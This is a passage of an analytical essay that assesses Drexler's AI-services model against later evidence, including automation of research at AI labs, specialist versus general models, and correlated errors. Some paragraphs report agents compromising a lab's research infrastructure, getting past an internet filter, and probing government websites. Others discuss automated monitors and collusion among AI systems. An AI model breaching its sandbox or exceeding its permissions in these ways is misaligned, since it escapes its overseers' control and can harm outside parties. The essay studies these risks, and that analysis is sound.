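Drexler's argument against AGI agents starts from the idea that people want particular jobs done. But some owners want money and don't care which jobs produce it. Gwern calls their ideal product "a money pump spitting cash at us". Unlike translating a document, making money has no point at which the task is finished. Another critic later granted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but thought they would disappoint an individual who just wanted a bigger bank balance while doing little or no supervision.

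Drexler had seen this difficulty, and had imagined a system pursuing money that might crash a power grid. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a system with the goal of maximizing shareholder value would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than others.

An owner could give a system a bounded goal, such as earning what it can this quarter on a fixed budget, using a list of permitted methods. Each limit might cost the owner some profit, and a rival might not impose it. High-frequency trading already works under this competitive pressure. Gwern points to the losses at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned, and argues that no firm in the business could put many people in the loop and stay profitable.

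Owners also want to keep their money and stay out of prison, so most have a selfish reason to accept limits that protect them from their own system. They have much less reason to pay for limits that protect only other people. The main question is whether law, liability or customers can make those limits worth paying for.

### How readers received the report

Few readers either accepted the whole model or dismissed it. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, reviewed the report in 2019. He was about 50% confident that the services approach, with normal vigilance from developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. He compared the report to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had first described machines that copy themselves, and after people began to fear runaway copying, he recommended tiny factories in which no single machine could copy itself. McCluskey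 thought nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer the factories, which were safer and had few drawbacks. He found the incentives for AI developers less clear, and doubted Drexler's assumption that fairly responsible organizations would be the first to develop advanced AI.

McCluskey also proposed two tests. The first was whether developers had to give their systems broad goals in order to compete, which would be a warning sign that something was wrong with the services model. The second used self-driving cars to test the value of separate parts. If a car's driving software had more than ten independently trained modules, that would support Drexler, and fewer would count against him.

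Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) explained the model to readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He wrote that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. He had three doubts. First, planning a defence against nuclear attack, which has few past examples, seemed to him to need common sense from thousands of fields, and he wasn't sure that a system with such breadth could remain just a service. Second, training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services. Third, choosing what to read or whose advice to seek might at some point become inseparable from high intelligence, which is close to Gwern's view.

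Alexander came to no conclusion. The model seemed like common sense once he had read it, and it worried him that he hadn't thought of it when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. He got one part wrong, describing fully automated AI research as a strange project that nobody would choose first, when it is central to Drexler's model.

The most common response was to accept the model for the near future but doubt it for later. Ngo thought that it might describe the early steps towards AGI well, but that it was a worse guide to the period that worried him most. He complained that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally fuzzy notion of a service, and he valued the model more as a research agenda than as a forecast. Shah similarly predicted that services would come first and unified systems later.

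### Drexler's revision in 2023

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He judged that its abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He thought they had strengthened his distinction between learning and acting, since they had learned a great deal from text without pursuing any goals. The models of human approval he had proposed now existed too. A system trying to serve people could consult a language model and learn that they don't want to be made happy by forced brain surgery.

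He also conceded that foundation models had not taken the specialized form he expected. He now thought that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles. But he admitted that such models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that unified agents must be more complex than services. He wrote that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and he considered their development likely. He also worried that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily imitate a dangerous agent and act like one, even without a rational reason to.

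These concessions weaken a key claim in his original argument, that any technology capable of producing an AGI agent could more easily supply services. If both are within reach, the difficulty of building an agent is no safeguard. He still held that agents add nothing worth the risk, and said he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer. He attributed their appeal to inertia, the convenience of picturing AI as a person, and bragging rights. One critic replied that he had left out the biggest reasons, which were economic and military. In a conflict, a single agent could observe, decide and act faster than a collection of services that had to coordinate.

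Drexler said he meant his model to add to work on dangerous agents, not replace it. He expected the most versatile services to become functionally equivalent to well-behaved general agents, but with a structure that people could more easily monitor, upgrade and correct. He expected the main threat to come from "misaligned humans", people who would do harm with AI through irresponsibility, malice or the pursuit of power.

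## Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

The fear that one agent will surpass all other systems rests largely on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. If that process requires a system that rewrites itself, a world of services would last only until somebody built one. Drexler answers that the explosion, if it happens, can come from ordinary research and development, with many systems each speeding up part of the work and none needing to modify itself.

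### From automated tasks to automated research

Section I.3 of his report gives the argument in three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every part of AI research.

The conclusion follows if the first step is true, and Drexler offers that step as a hypothesis. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people at everything has already accepted it. But the argument doesn't establish when or in what order tasks would be automated, or what kind of system would do the work, since a single agent could also perform every research task. Drexler argues that no such agent is necessary because writing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips are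 loosely connected jobs, none of which requires competence at everything.

When Drexler wrote, programs were already choosing the settings for training runs and finding better network designs and learning rules. People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and he expected this to require human insight for some time. He thought even narrow automation would matter because it lets researchers test and combine ideas much faster.

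Section 10 describes an AI development pipeline that would gradually become automated. Researchers produce general-purpose parts, such as algorithms and training methods. Developers combine these parts with existing components, train the result on examples of a particular job, and revise it based on its score. Users then use the finished system. An AI system that does the developers' work is itself a product of this pipeline. If a search program finds a training method that halves the cost of training, every later system becomes cheaper to train, including the next search program. In a sense the technology improves itself, although no program edits its own code. People's work shifts from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results.

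Even a developer who wanted a self-improving agent would pass through this stage, since skill at building AI comes before the skills needed to seize power. According to Section 11, any system with that skill will have weaker predecessors that its developers already know how to train and use, so they can speed up their own research first. By the time anyone finishes a self-improving agent, other laboratories may have sped up too, so the agent would be competing with humans who have AI assistance. How much this helps depends on how evenly the technology has spread. If one laboratory is far ahead, its agent would face weak competition even if AI-assisted research came first.

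### Why the last few tasks matter most

Drexler calls this process "asymptotically recursive" because the share of AI research that machines do could approach 100% without necessarily reaching it. Each increase would help produce the next, so the effects would start long before full recursion, the point at which no human work remains.

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how those effects might grow. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes a share *f* of the work instant while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*).

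| Share of work made instant | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

If a project takes 100 days, automating the first half of the work saves 50 days and doubles the speed, while going from 98% to 99% automation also doubles the speed but saves only one day. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work with only moderate acceleration, then speed up enormously as the last human tasks disappeared. It could also get stuck at 80% for years, which would limit it to five times its original speed.

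Real automation usually makes work faster without making it instant. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), which is known as Amdahl's law. Partial help with most of the work can therefore be worth more than full automation of a small part. Doubling the speed of 90% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.8, while making 26% of it instant gives about 1.35.

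The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but the tasks in research change. Automation lets people attempt work they would otherwise have skipped, which raises output without finishing the original project any sooner. It also creates new tasks, such as checking what the machines produced. An experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week still takes a week when software writes all the code, so even a laboratory that had automated every task would be limited by its computing power.

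### What the laboratories have measured

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research AI does. The figures come from the companies' own records, and both companies sell the systems they measured.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that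 solves the problem.

Two other OpenAI findings help show which tasks still need people. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, but the company's computing power had grown considerably too, so automation can't explain the whole increase. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers.

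Anthropic's figures show the same gap between output and progress. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The 80% figure does not correspond to the 80% row of the table, because writing code is only one part of research and engineers still have to direct and review what Claude writes. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law to explain it.

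Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was, so it isn't an estimate of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models.

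The evidence on choosing goals is weaker. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time.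 The second set is a better guide to whether Claude could replace a researcher's judgement, because the first includes only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which came from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its research at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. In August, it put more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

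If Claude did its 26% share instantly and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be about 1.35. The true speed-up could be lower or higher, because a person still supervises the work Claude leads, and Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead. Estimating it requires data on how researchers' use of their time has changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tracking this, along with the share of research spending that goes to capital and any attempts by AI systems to subvert their developers, because benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these figures, since Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable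 to its employees'.

The record supports Drexler on the structure of automation. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. People set the goals, agents do pieces of the work, and other software checks the results. Neither company's figures describe a system that rewrites itself.

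He was less accurate about which kind of system would do the work. In Section 10 he expected "diverse, specialized AI tools", but at both companies general-purpose models now write the code, run the experiments and look for bugs. When Claude helps build the next Claude, the two are still separate systems, but they belong to the same family and have similar abilities. This still differs from a self-improving agent mainly because people decide what to build and whether to release it. An AL5 system would find a problem, plan the work, test a solution and deploy it without them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says the system would work under human supervision.

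### Whether research loops can stay harmless

Competition would push laboratories to remove people who slow research down, so Drexler also had to explain why very fast research would be safe. In Section 24, he divides human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. Someone who must approve every experiment participates in the research and can delay it. People guide research by deciding which results are valuable, and monitor it by watching its use of resources and the abilities of its products. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so a laboratory can give up participation for speed and keep the roles that safety depends on.

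Drexler separates basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, components and training methods, which have no direct effect on the world until somebody builds an application with them. A recursive improvement loop could therefore run at full speed without directly affecting anything outside the laboratory.

This was a good description of automated research in 2017. A program proposed a network design, trained it on pictures and recorded the score. The network could not act on anything. By 2026, laboratories were developing general models that operate computers, and training such a model means letting it run code and use tools. The research loop now contains systems that act, and only the laboratory's security separates them from the outside world.

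That barrier failed at OpenAI in July 2026, in the events that led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that hosted its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A smaller failure followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

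Drexler wrote only that research loops *need not* affect the world, and a laboratory could still isolate its loops more strictly. But the loops he described were harmless because of the kind of research people were doing at the time. Once the research is about agents, isolation takes continuous effort, and a mistake can affect other people. Drexler partly anticipated this in Section 10.7, where he warned that tightly coupled research components might produce "radically unsafe agent behaviors" that nobody intended. In Section 11.7 he expected developers to notice such arrangements and avoid them, but at OpenAI they noticed only after the damage had occurred.

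The evidence also counts against the claim that safety need not slow research. OpenAI's use of computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams adapted to the new restrictions. On 7 August it tightened security further for Astra, its newest model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class work fell by another 59.2% in the following week. But researchers found other uses for the chips, and computing power for work on other models rose by 17.2%. This made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed. Anyone hoping to control a research loop by restricting its most dangerous component should expect a similar shift.

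Automated monitoring has kept pace better. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This is close to what Drexler proposed, since the monitoring barely delays the work. It also means the people overseeing the loop see mostly what software selects for them.

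Code review doesn't fit neatly into Drexler's categories. A reviewer at Anthropic checks for dangerous mistakes, which is monitoring, but the work waits until the review is finished, which is the delay he associates with participation. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is enough to help human reviewers but not a good reason to remove them. Yet as Claude writes code faster, waiting for each human review holds up more work, which is the pressure Gwern described when he argued that agents would displace tools.

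Drexler wrote in section 1 that AI development could reach a pace that was "readily controlled" and had no obvious limits. OpenAI is less confident. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume safety work will keep up. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

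## General-purpose models and reasoning that spans many fields

Drexler didn't expect general-purpose models to do so much of the work in AI research and other fields. If a single model can do nearly any job, it isn't clear why general ability would come from many services.

### One model instead of thousands

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, made this objection in 2023. He still agreed with much of Drexler's report, but he thought the picture of AI development he had taken from it was out of date. In that picture, developers train a new system from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as the task allows. Automation then spreads from the tasks that need the least computing power to those that need the most.

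Barnett thought building a separate model for each task made sense only while training was cheap. In his example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with one adapted model. Anyone who can afford to automate the first task can soon afford the rest, so the tasks are all automated at about the same time.

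The example depends heavily on how the cost is split between the general model and its adaptations. If the general model cost $900 billion and each adaptation $100 billion, a hundred tasks would cost $10.9 trillion, and automation would again spread gradually. Still, adapting a language model to a new job has cost far less than training one.

Barnett allowed that Drexler might not have intended the picture he was criticizing, and the report is more flexible than that picture. In section 39, Drexler imagines software that represents tasks and services as points in the same mathematical space and sends each request to the nearest service. If no service is close enough, developers can take a nearby network and train it further for the new task. Drexler didn't foresee that a single network could be the starting point for almost every task.

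In his 2023 review of his own report, Drexler offered an answer to Barnett: "generality facilitates specialization". Because Drexler defines a service by its job, a hundred services can run on one model. Barnett also expected specialization to survive, because general models are expensive to run. A developer who has adapted one to a job therefore has reason to shrink it until it is only just good enough. Barnett expected small models to end up doing translation, but thought a system doing a chief executive's job might need to be more general than any human.

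### How one model becomes many services

The lightest method is prompting, in which a developer writes instructions, and perhaps supplies documents, that the model processes before each request. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of one job. Distillation, one of Drexler's controls, trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

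In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA used several of these methods together. They wanted a small model that was good at programming contests, so they trained it on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a larger general model. Its single-attempt score on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, rose from 130 to 280 out of 600. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed every test, added another 11 points. The team also made a much larger model run 3.7 times as fast by storing its weights with less precision and making other changes, but its single-attempt score fell from 59.4% to 52.8%.

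A developer with several such models can add routing, which sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. For example, a small model might cost 1 cent per request and a large one 20 cents. If the small model tries every request and passes the fifth it can't handle to the large one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 cents, a quarter of the cost of using the large model alone.

These methods limit a service to very different degrees. Distillation can leave out abilities that a job doesn't need, but a tax adviser made by prompting keeps everything else the model learned, and a user who finds the right wording may be able to use it. The limits on a service that is only a prompt depend on how reliably the model follows that prompt and on the software that restricts its tools.

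### Specialists against generalists

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which describes three OpenAI systems, comes closest to a direct comparison between specialized and general models. OpenAI built the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 extra training on programming and a hand-built strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped the programs whose outputs matched. A formula that engineers had tuned on earlier contests then picked what to submit.

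o1-ioi scored 213 points in the live competition, better than about half of the contestants. Picking 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156 on average. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, without the hand-built strategy. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360.

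| System | 2024 IOI, 50 submissions | Rating on the contest site Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | no score reported | 1673 |
| o1-ioi (specialized) | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 (general, newer) | 395.64 | 2724 |

Specialization raised o1's Codeforces rating by 541 points, and o3, the next general model, scored 510 points above that. o3 had also learned part of the engineers' strategy in training. When it couldn't easily check a fast program, it often wrote a slow, simple one and compared their answers.

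The comparison was uneven, though, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power and more recent data, tested it after the event, and didn't build a specialized version of o3 to test against it. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a specialized model can lose its lead within one generation of general models.

Mathematics followed a similar course. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems with two custom systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. According to Simon Willison's weblog, people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported solving five problems, for 35 of 42 points, with models that wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limits. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI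 mathlete* (2025) presented these results as progress by general-purpose models.

OpenAI claimed that its model was not built for the International Math Olympiad (IMO), according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google, however, had given its version of Gemini extra training on proofs and supplied it with a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. Neither model was on sale. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that when researchers tested public models on the same problems, none scored above 13 points.

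By 2026 the contest was no longer hard enough to separate the two approaches. Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks from the official graders, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). An investor then tried the problems on general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot and on a system from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up, and reported that all four got perfect scores. AI agents running on Claude did the grading in that test, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026).

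The best recent evidence for specialists is the rest of NVIDIA's project. After its training, the small model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time, beat the untuned version of a model with 550 billion on the 2025 IOI problems. When the team let it revise its programs over five rounds, using the score from each round, it reached 468 points, above the gold threshold of 438.3. In 2026 the team ran a tuned version of the large model unofficially during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. Using up to 760 graphics processors, it scored 535.4, ahead of the best human's 498.27.

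However, a general model still did better at single attempts. GLM-5.2 earned 66% of the available points on the 2025 problems, compared with 48.5% for the small specialist and 50.7% for the large one. When Ficek and colleagues retrained the large specialist on solutions written by GLM-5.2, its score rose to 59.4%. Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, which shows how much a specialist can depend on a generalist. These figures don't show how GLM-5.2 would do with the same five rounds of revision. Light tuning of the large model also beat heavy tuning of the small one on all three of the team's tests.

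A model's performance also depends on the procedure used to run it. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, by generating many programs and selecting among them.

Businesses have to weigh the quality of each answer against its cost, which matters much less in contests. Another group at NVIDIA argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive tasks, and that small models are cheaper and good enough for many of them. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as reasoning that links many facts or judgements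 that affect safety. Neither paper settles the matter by experiment, but the cost argument is sound for routine steps, and it leaves reasoning across fields to large general models.

### Shared weights, shared mistakes

Drexler wanted many separate systems partly so that they could check one another. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a design. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of the faults get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model, they may miss nearly the same 10%, so the second and third reviews would catch almost no additional faults.

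In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' errors are from independent. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. A safeguard that looks for disagreement between two models would therefore miss 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

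The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates the problem, since some wrong answers are tempting enough that independent people would also agree on them. But models from the same company agreed more often, which can't be due to the questions alone. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. When two related Llama models, one adapted to handle images, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

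Buying models from several companies helps less than it seems to, because the models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), researchers compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Some answers may have been in the training data, which makes these figures harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the errors are similar because developers train similar designs on much the same internet text and tune them in similar ways.

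Correlated errors do the most damage when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated stronger models for the same reason. They also simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had chosen independently at random. Part of that gap is harmless, because good judges of the same applicants should partly agree.

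Drexler's argument that AI systems won't secretly cooperate against their users depends on the same diversity. In section 20 he lists similarity, such as shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that make collusion easier. In 2023 he thought developers could diversify their models through training, fine-tuning and prompting, but the Llama pair suggests that adapting a model for a new role can leave most of its mistakes in place. A new role can still help with faults the model is able to recognize, since a model told to attack a design may notice one it overlooked while drafting.

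Shared weights also make repairs easier because a correction, like an error, reaches every system that uses them at once, as it does in Drexler's fleet of self-driving cars. Barnett thought that the technology might be easier to control if only a few developers made the underlying models, which could roughly offset the risk of inherited flaws.

### Breadth and persistence

Even if many services can run on one model, some work may not fit into a service. Strategy, scientific synthesis and running a company all draw on many fields. Alexander doubted that a system that broad could remain just a service, and Ngo doubted that anyone could split such work into parts. Running a company is also hard to turn into a service because it has no natural end and its goals change.

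These doubts concern both breadth, meaning how many fields a system can reason about together, and persistence, meaning how long it keeps its goals, memory and authority to act. Drexler's reply in section 21 addresses breadth by arguing that a system can have knowledge of almost any subject and still do one bounded job, such as translation. General models make this reply stronger than it was in 2019, because a single model can now read the biology, contracts and accounts together, answer one question about them and stop.

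His reply on persistence is thinner. In section 27 he notes that organizations normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances change, so they can ask for advice, adopt it and ask again later. Whether that is enough depends on what happens between requests.

### A consultation or a mandate

Suppose a company has two experimental drugs, A and B, and $200 million to spend. An early trial of either drug costs $40 million and has a 50% chance of success. A drug that passes can enter a late trial, which costs $120 million and succeeds 60% of the time. An approved drug is worth $800 million. Another firm offers $60 million for the rights to both drugs today.

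The company asks an AI service for advice. The estimates come from different fields, and they affect one another. A lower dose of A might be safer, for instance, but might need a longer trial that uses up years of the patent. This is where breadth is valuable, because specialists who each pass along one number could miss the connection. The service returns three options and then its job is over:

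| Option | Most the company could spend | Chance of an approved drug | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the rights to both drugs | $0 | 0% | $60 million |
| Test A, and continue only if it passes | $160 million | 30% | $140 million |
| Test both, then fund one that passes | $200 million | 45% | $190 million |

The second option has an expected cost of $100 million ($40 million plus half of $120 million) and an expected value of $240 million (30% of $800 million). No option is best on every measure, so the owners choose according to how much risk they can bear.

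The advice already allows for new information. If the company committed all $160 million to A at the start, its expected profit would be $80 million. The rule "stop if the early trial fails" therefore adds $60 million to the expected profit. The service can write this rule down on the first day, and following it requires no intelligence or lasting agent.

Now suppose the company instead gives an AI system a standing mandate to run the portfolio and increase its value for ten years, with access to the budget and the power to sign contracts. This should help when something unplanned happens. For example, a rival might report during A's late trial that drugs of this type damage the liver, which ends A's chances. A standing manager would stop the trial immediately. A company that asks for fresh advice every three months would learn of the problem six weeks later on average. If the trial lasts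 two years, it costs $5 million a month, so the delay would waste about $7.5 million. The company could avoid most of that loss by adding another bounded service that monitors the medical news and triggers an early review.

Memory is harder to replace. After three years, a standing manager might know which laboratory's results tend to be optimistic, or what worried the regulator's staff in a meeting. A new consultation can draw only on the company's files. People can read and correct written records, but nobody writes down everything that later turns out to matter.

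Initiative is the part of the value that requires persistence. A consultation answers the question the company asked, but a standing manager might notice that a bankrupt competitor is auctioning a compound that would work well with B, and buy it within three days. Quarterly advice, however good, would miss that opportunity, and so would the news service unless somebody had thought to have it watch for bankruptcies.

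How much a company loses by relying on consultations depends on how quickly its field moves. Drug trials take years, and as Drexler notes in section 28, the law generally requires people to oversee them, so most of the value in this example is available without a mandate. A trading firm would lose far more by relying on consultations. The mandate also has a drawback that the table leaves out. A system told to increase the portfolio's value gains from playing down a side effect, while an adviser scored on the accuracy of its estimates does not.

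A company could divide the mandate into a service that watches for news, an adviser it consults every quarter, and a negotiator with a price limit and a deadline. Each of these jobs ends, but someone still has to notice when an unexpected event matters and decide what to ask next, and that job has no end. If a person does it, the services model still applies, but the company reacts only as fast as that person. If an AI system does it, the company has still built most of the standing manager.

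## Division of labor in firms, software and compound AI systems

If a company replaces a permanent manager with a news monitor, an adviser and a negotiator, someone must give each one the information it needs, combine the results and notice anything missed. The services model can compete with a single general agent only if the benefits of dividing the work outweigh this added coordination.

### Organizations and software modules

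In section 38, Drexler argues that superhuman ability already exists in organizations. Nobody could build an airliner alone, but an aircraft manufacturer can, because it employs people with different knowledge to do different tasks. He cites Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which ten workers who divided up the steps made about 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained worker alone could not have made twenty.

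Division of labor helps people learn as well as produce. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so different people can study them at the same time. The manager of a chemical plant coordinates all four but needs only a little of what each specialist knows. Drexler argues that, as with bridge design, a single opaque system would need the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

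Drexler found signs of specialization inside a single network. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they specialized in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This supports Drexler's view that specialization is efficient, but it offers little support for his safety argument, because the small networks were parts of one model and exchanged nothing that a person could read.

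Software offers a better model for safety. Engineers build large programs from modules, each with an interface that specifies what other parts may send it and what they will get back. An online shop, for example, sends a payment module an amount and card details, and gets back an approval or a refusal. The shop's programmers don't need to know how the module works, and its makers can rewrite it without breaking the shop. In section I.5 Drexler proposes thinking about AI in the same way. Engineers would start from a behavior they want and ask how to implement it, instead of starting from a complex system and asking what it will do.

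### Matching requests to services

If thousands of services exist, something has to send each request to the right one. The shared space of tasks and services in section 39 of Drexler's report is one way to do this. He pictures services as tiles that cover parts of the space, so a broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a job that no service can do yet. Software could use the space to find a service in these steps:

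1. A neural network converts each service into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in the space.
2. Another network converts each request into a position in the same space. Developers train the two networks together so that a request lands near the services that suit it. The position can reflect the subject, the kind of output, and conditions such as speed or safety.
3. Software compares the positions, usually by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If each list has length 1 (its squared entries add up to 1), identical positions score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.
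4. The request goes to the service with the highest score, or to several high scorers.
5. If no score is high enough, the request goes to a slower and more expensive service that adapts an existing system or trains a new one. Behind that service stand research systems that look for new designs and training methods.

Real embeddings have tens to thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the entries stand for language, law and images, and a client wants a German contract translated into English. The request has the position (0.8, 0.6, 0).

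| Service | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Legal translator | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Face recognizer | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A legal translation task, for example, would go to a legal translator. Finding such a match among millions of candidates was practical even in 2018. Drexler cites a method, then used by the Chinese retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that found 100 close matches among more than ten million items within milliseconds on one processor.

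The training in step 2 is the difficult part. A service can land near a request because the two sound alike and still do the job badly. Drexler suggests arranging the space so that distance predicts measured performance, which requires records of how well many services did on many tasks. A shop has such records in its clicks and purchases, but few exist for unusual engineering jobs. In his 2023 review, Drexler thought that fairly stable patterns of delegation matched current practice better than this fluid arrangement.

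### Why firms exist

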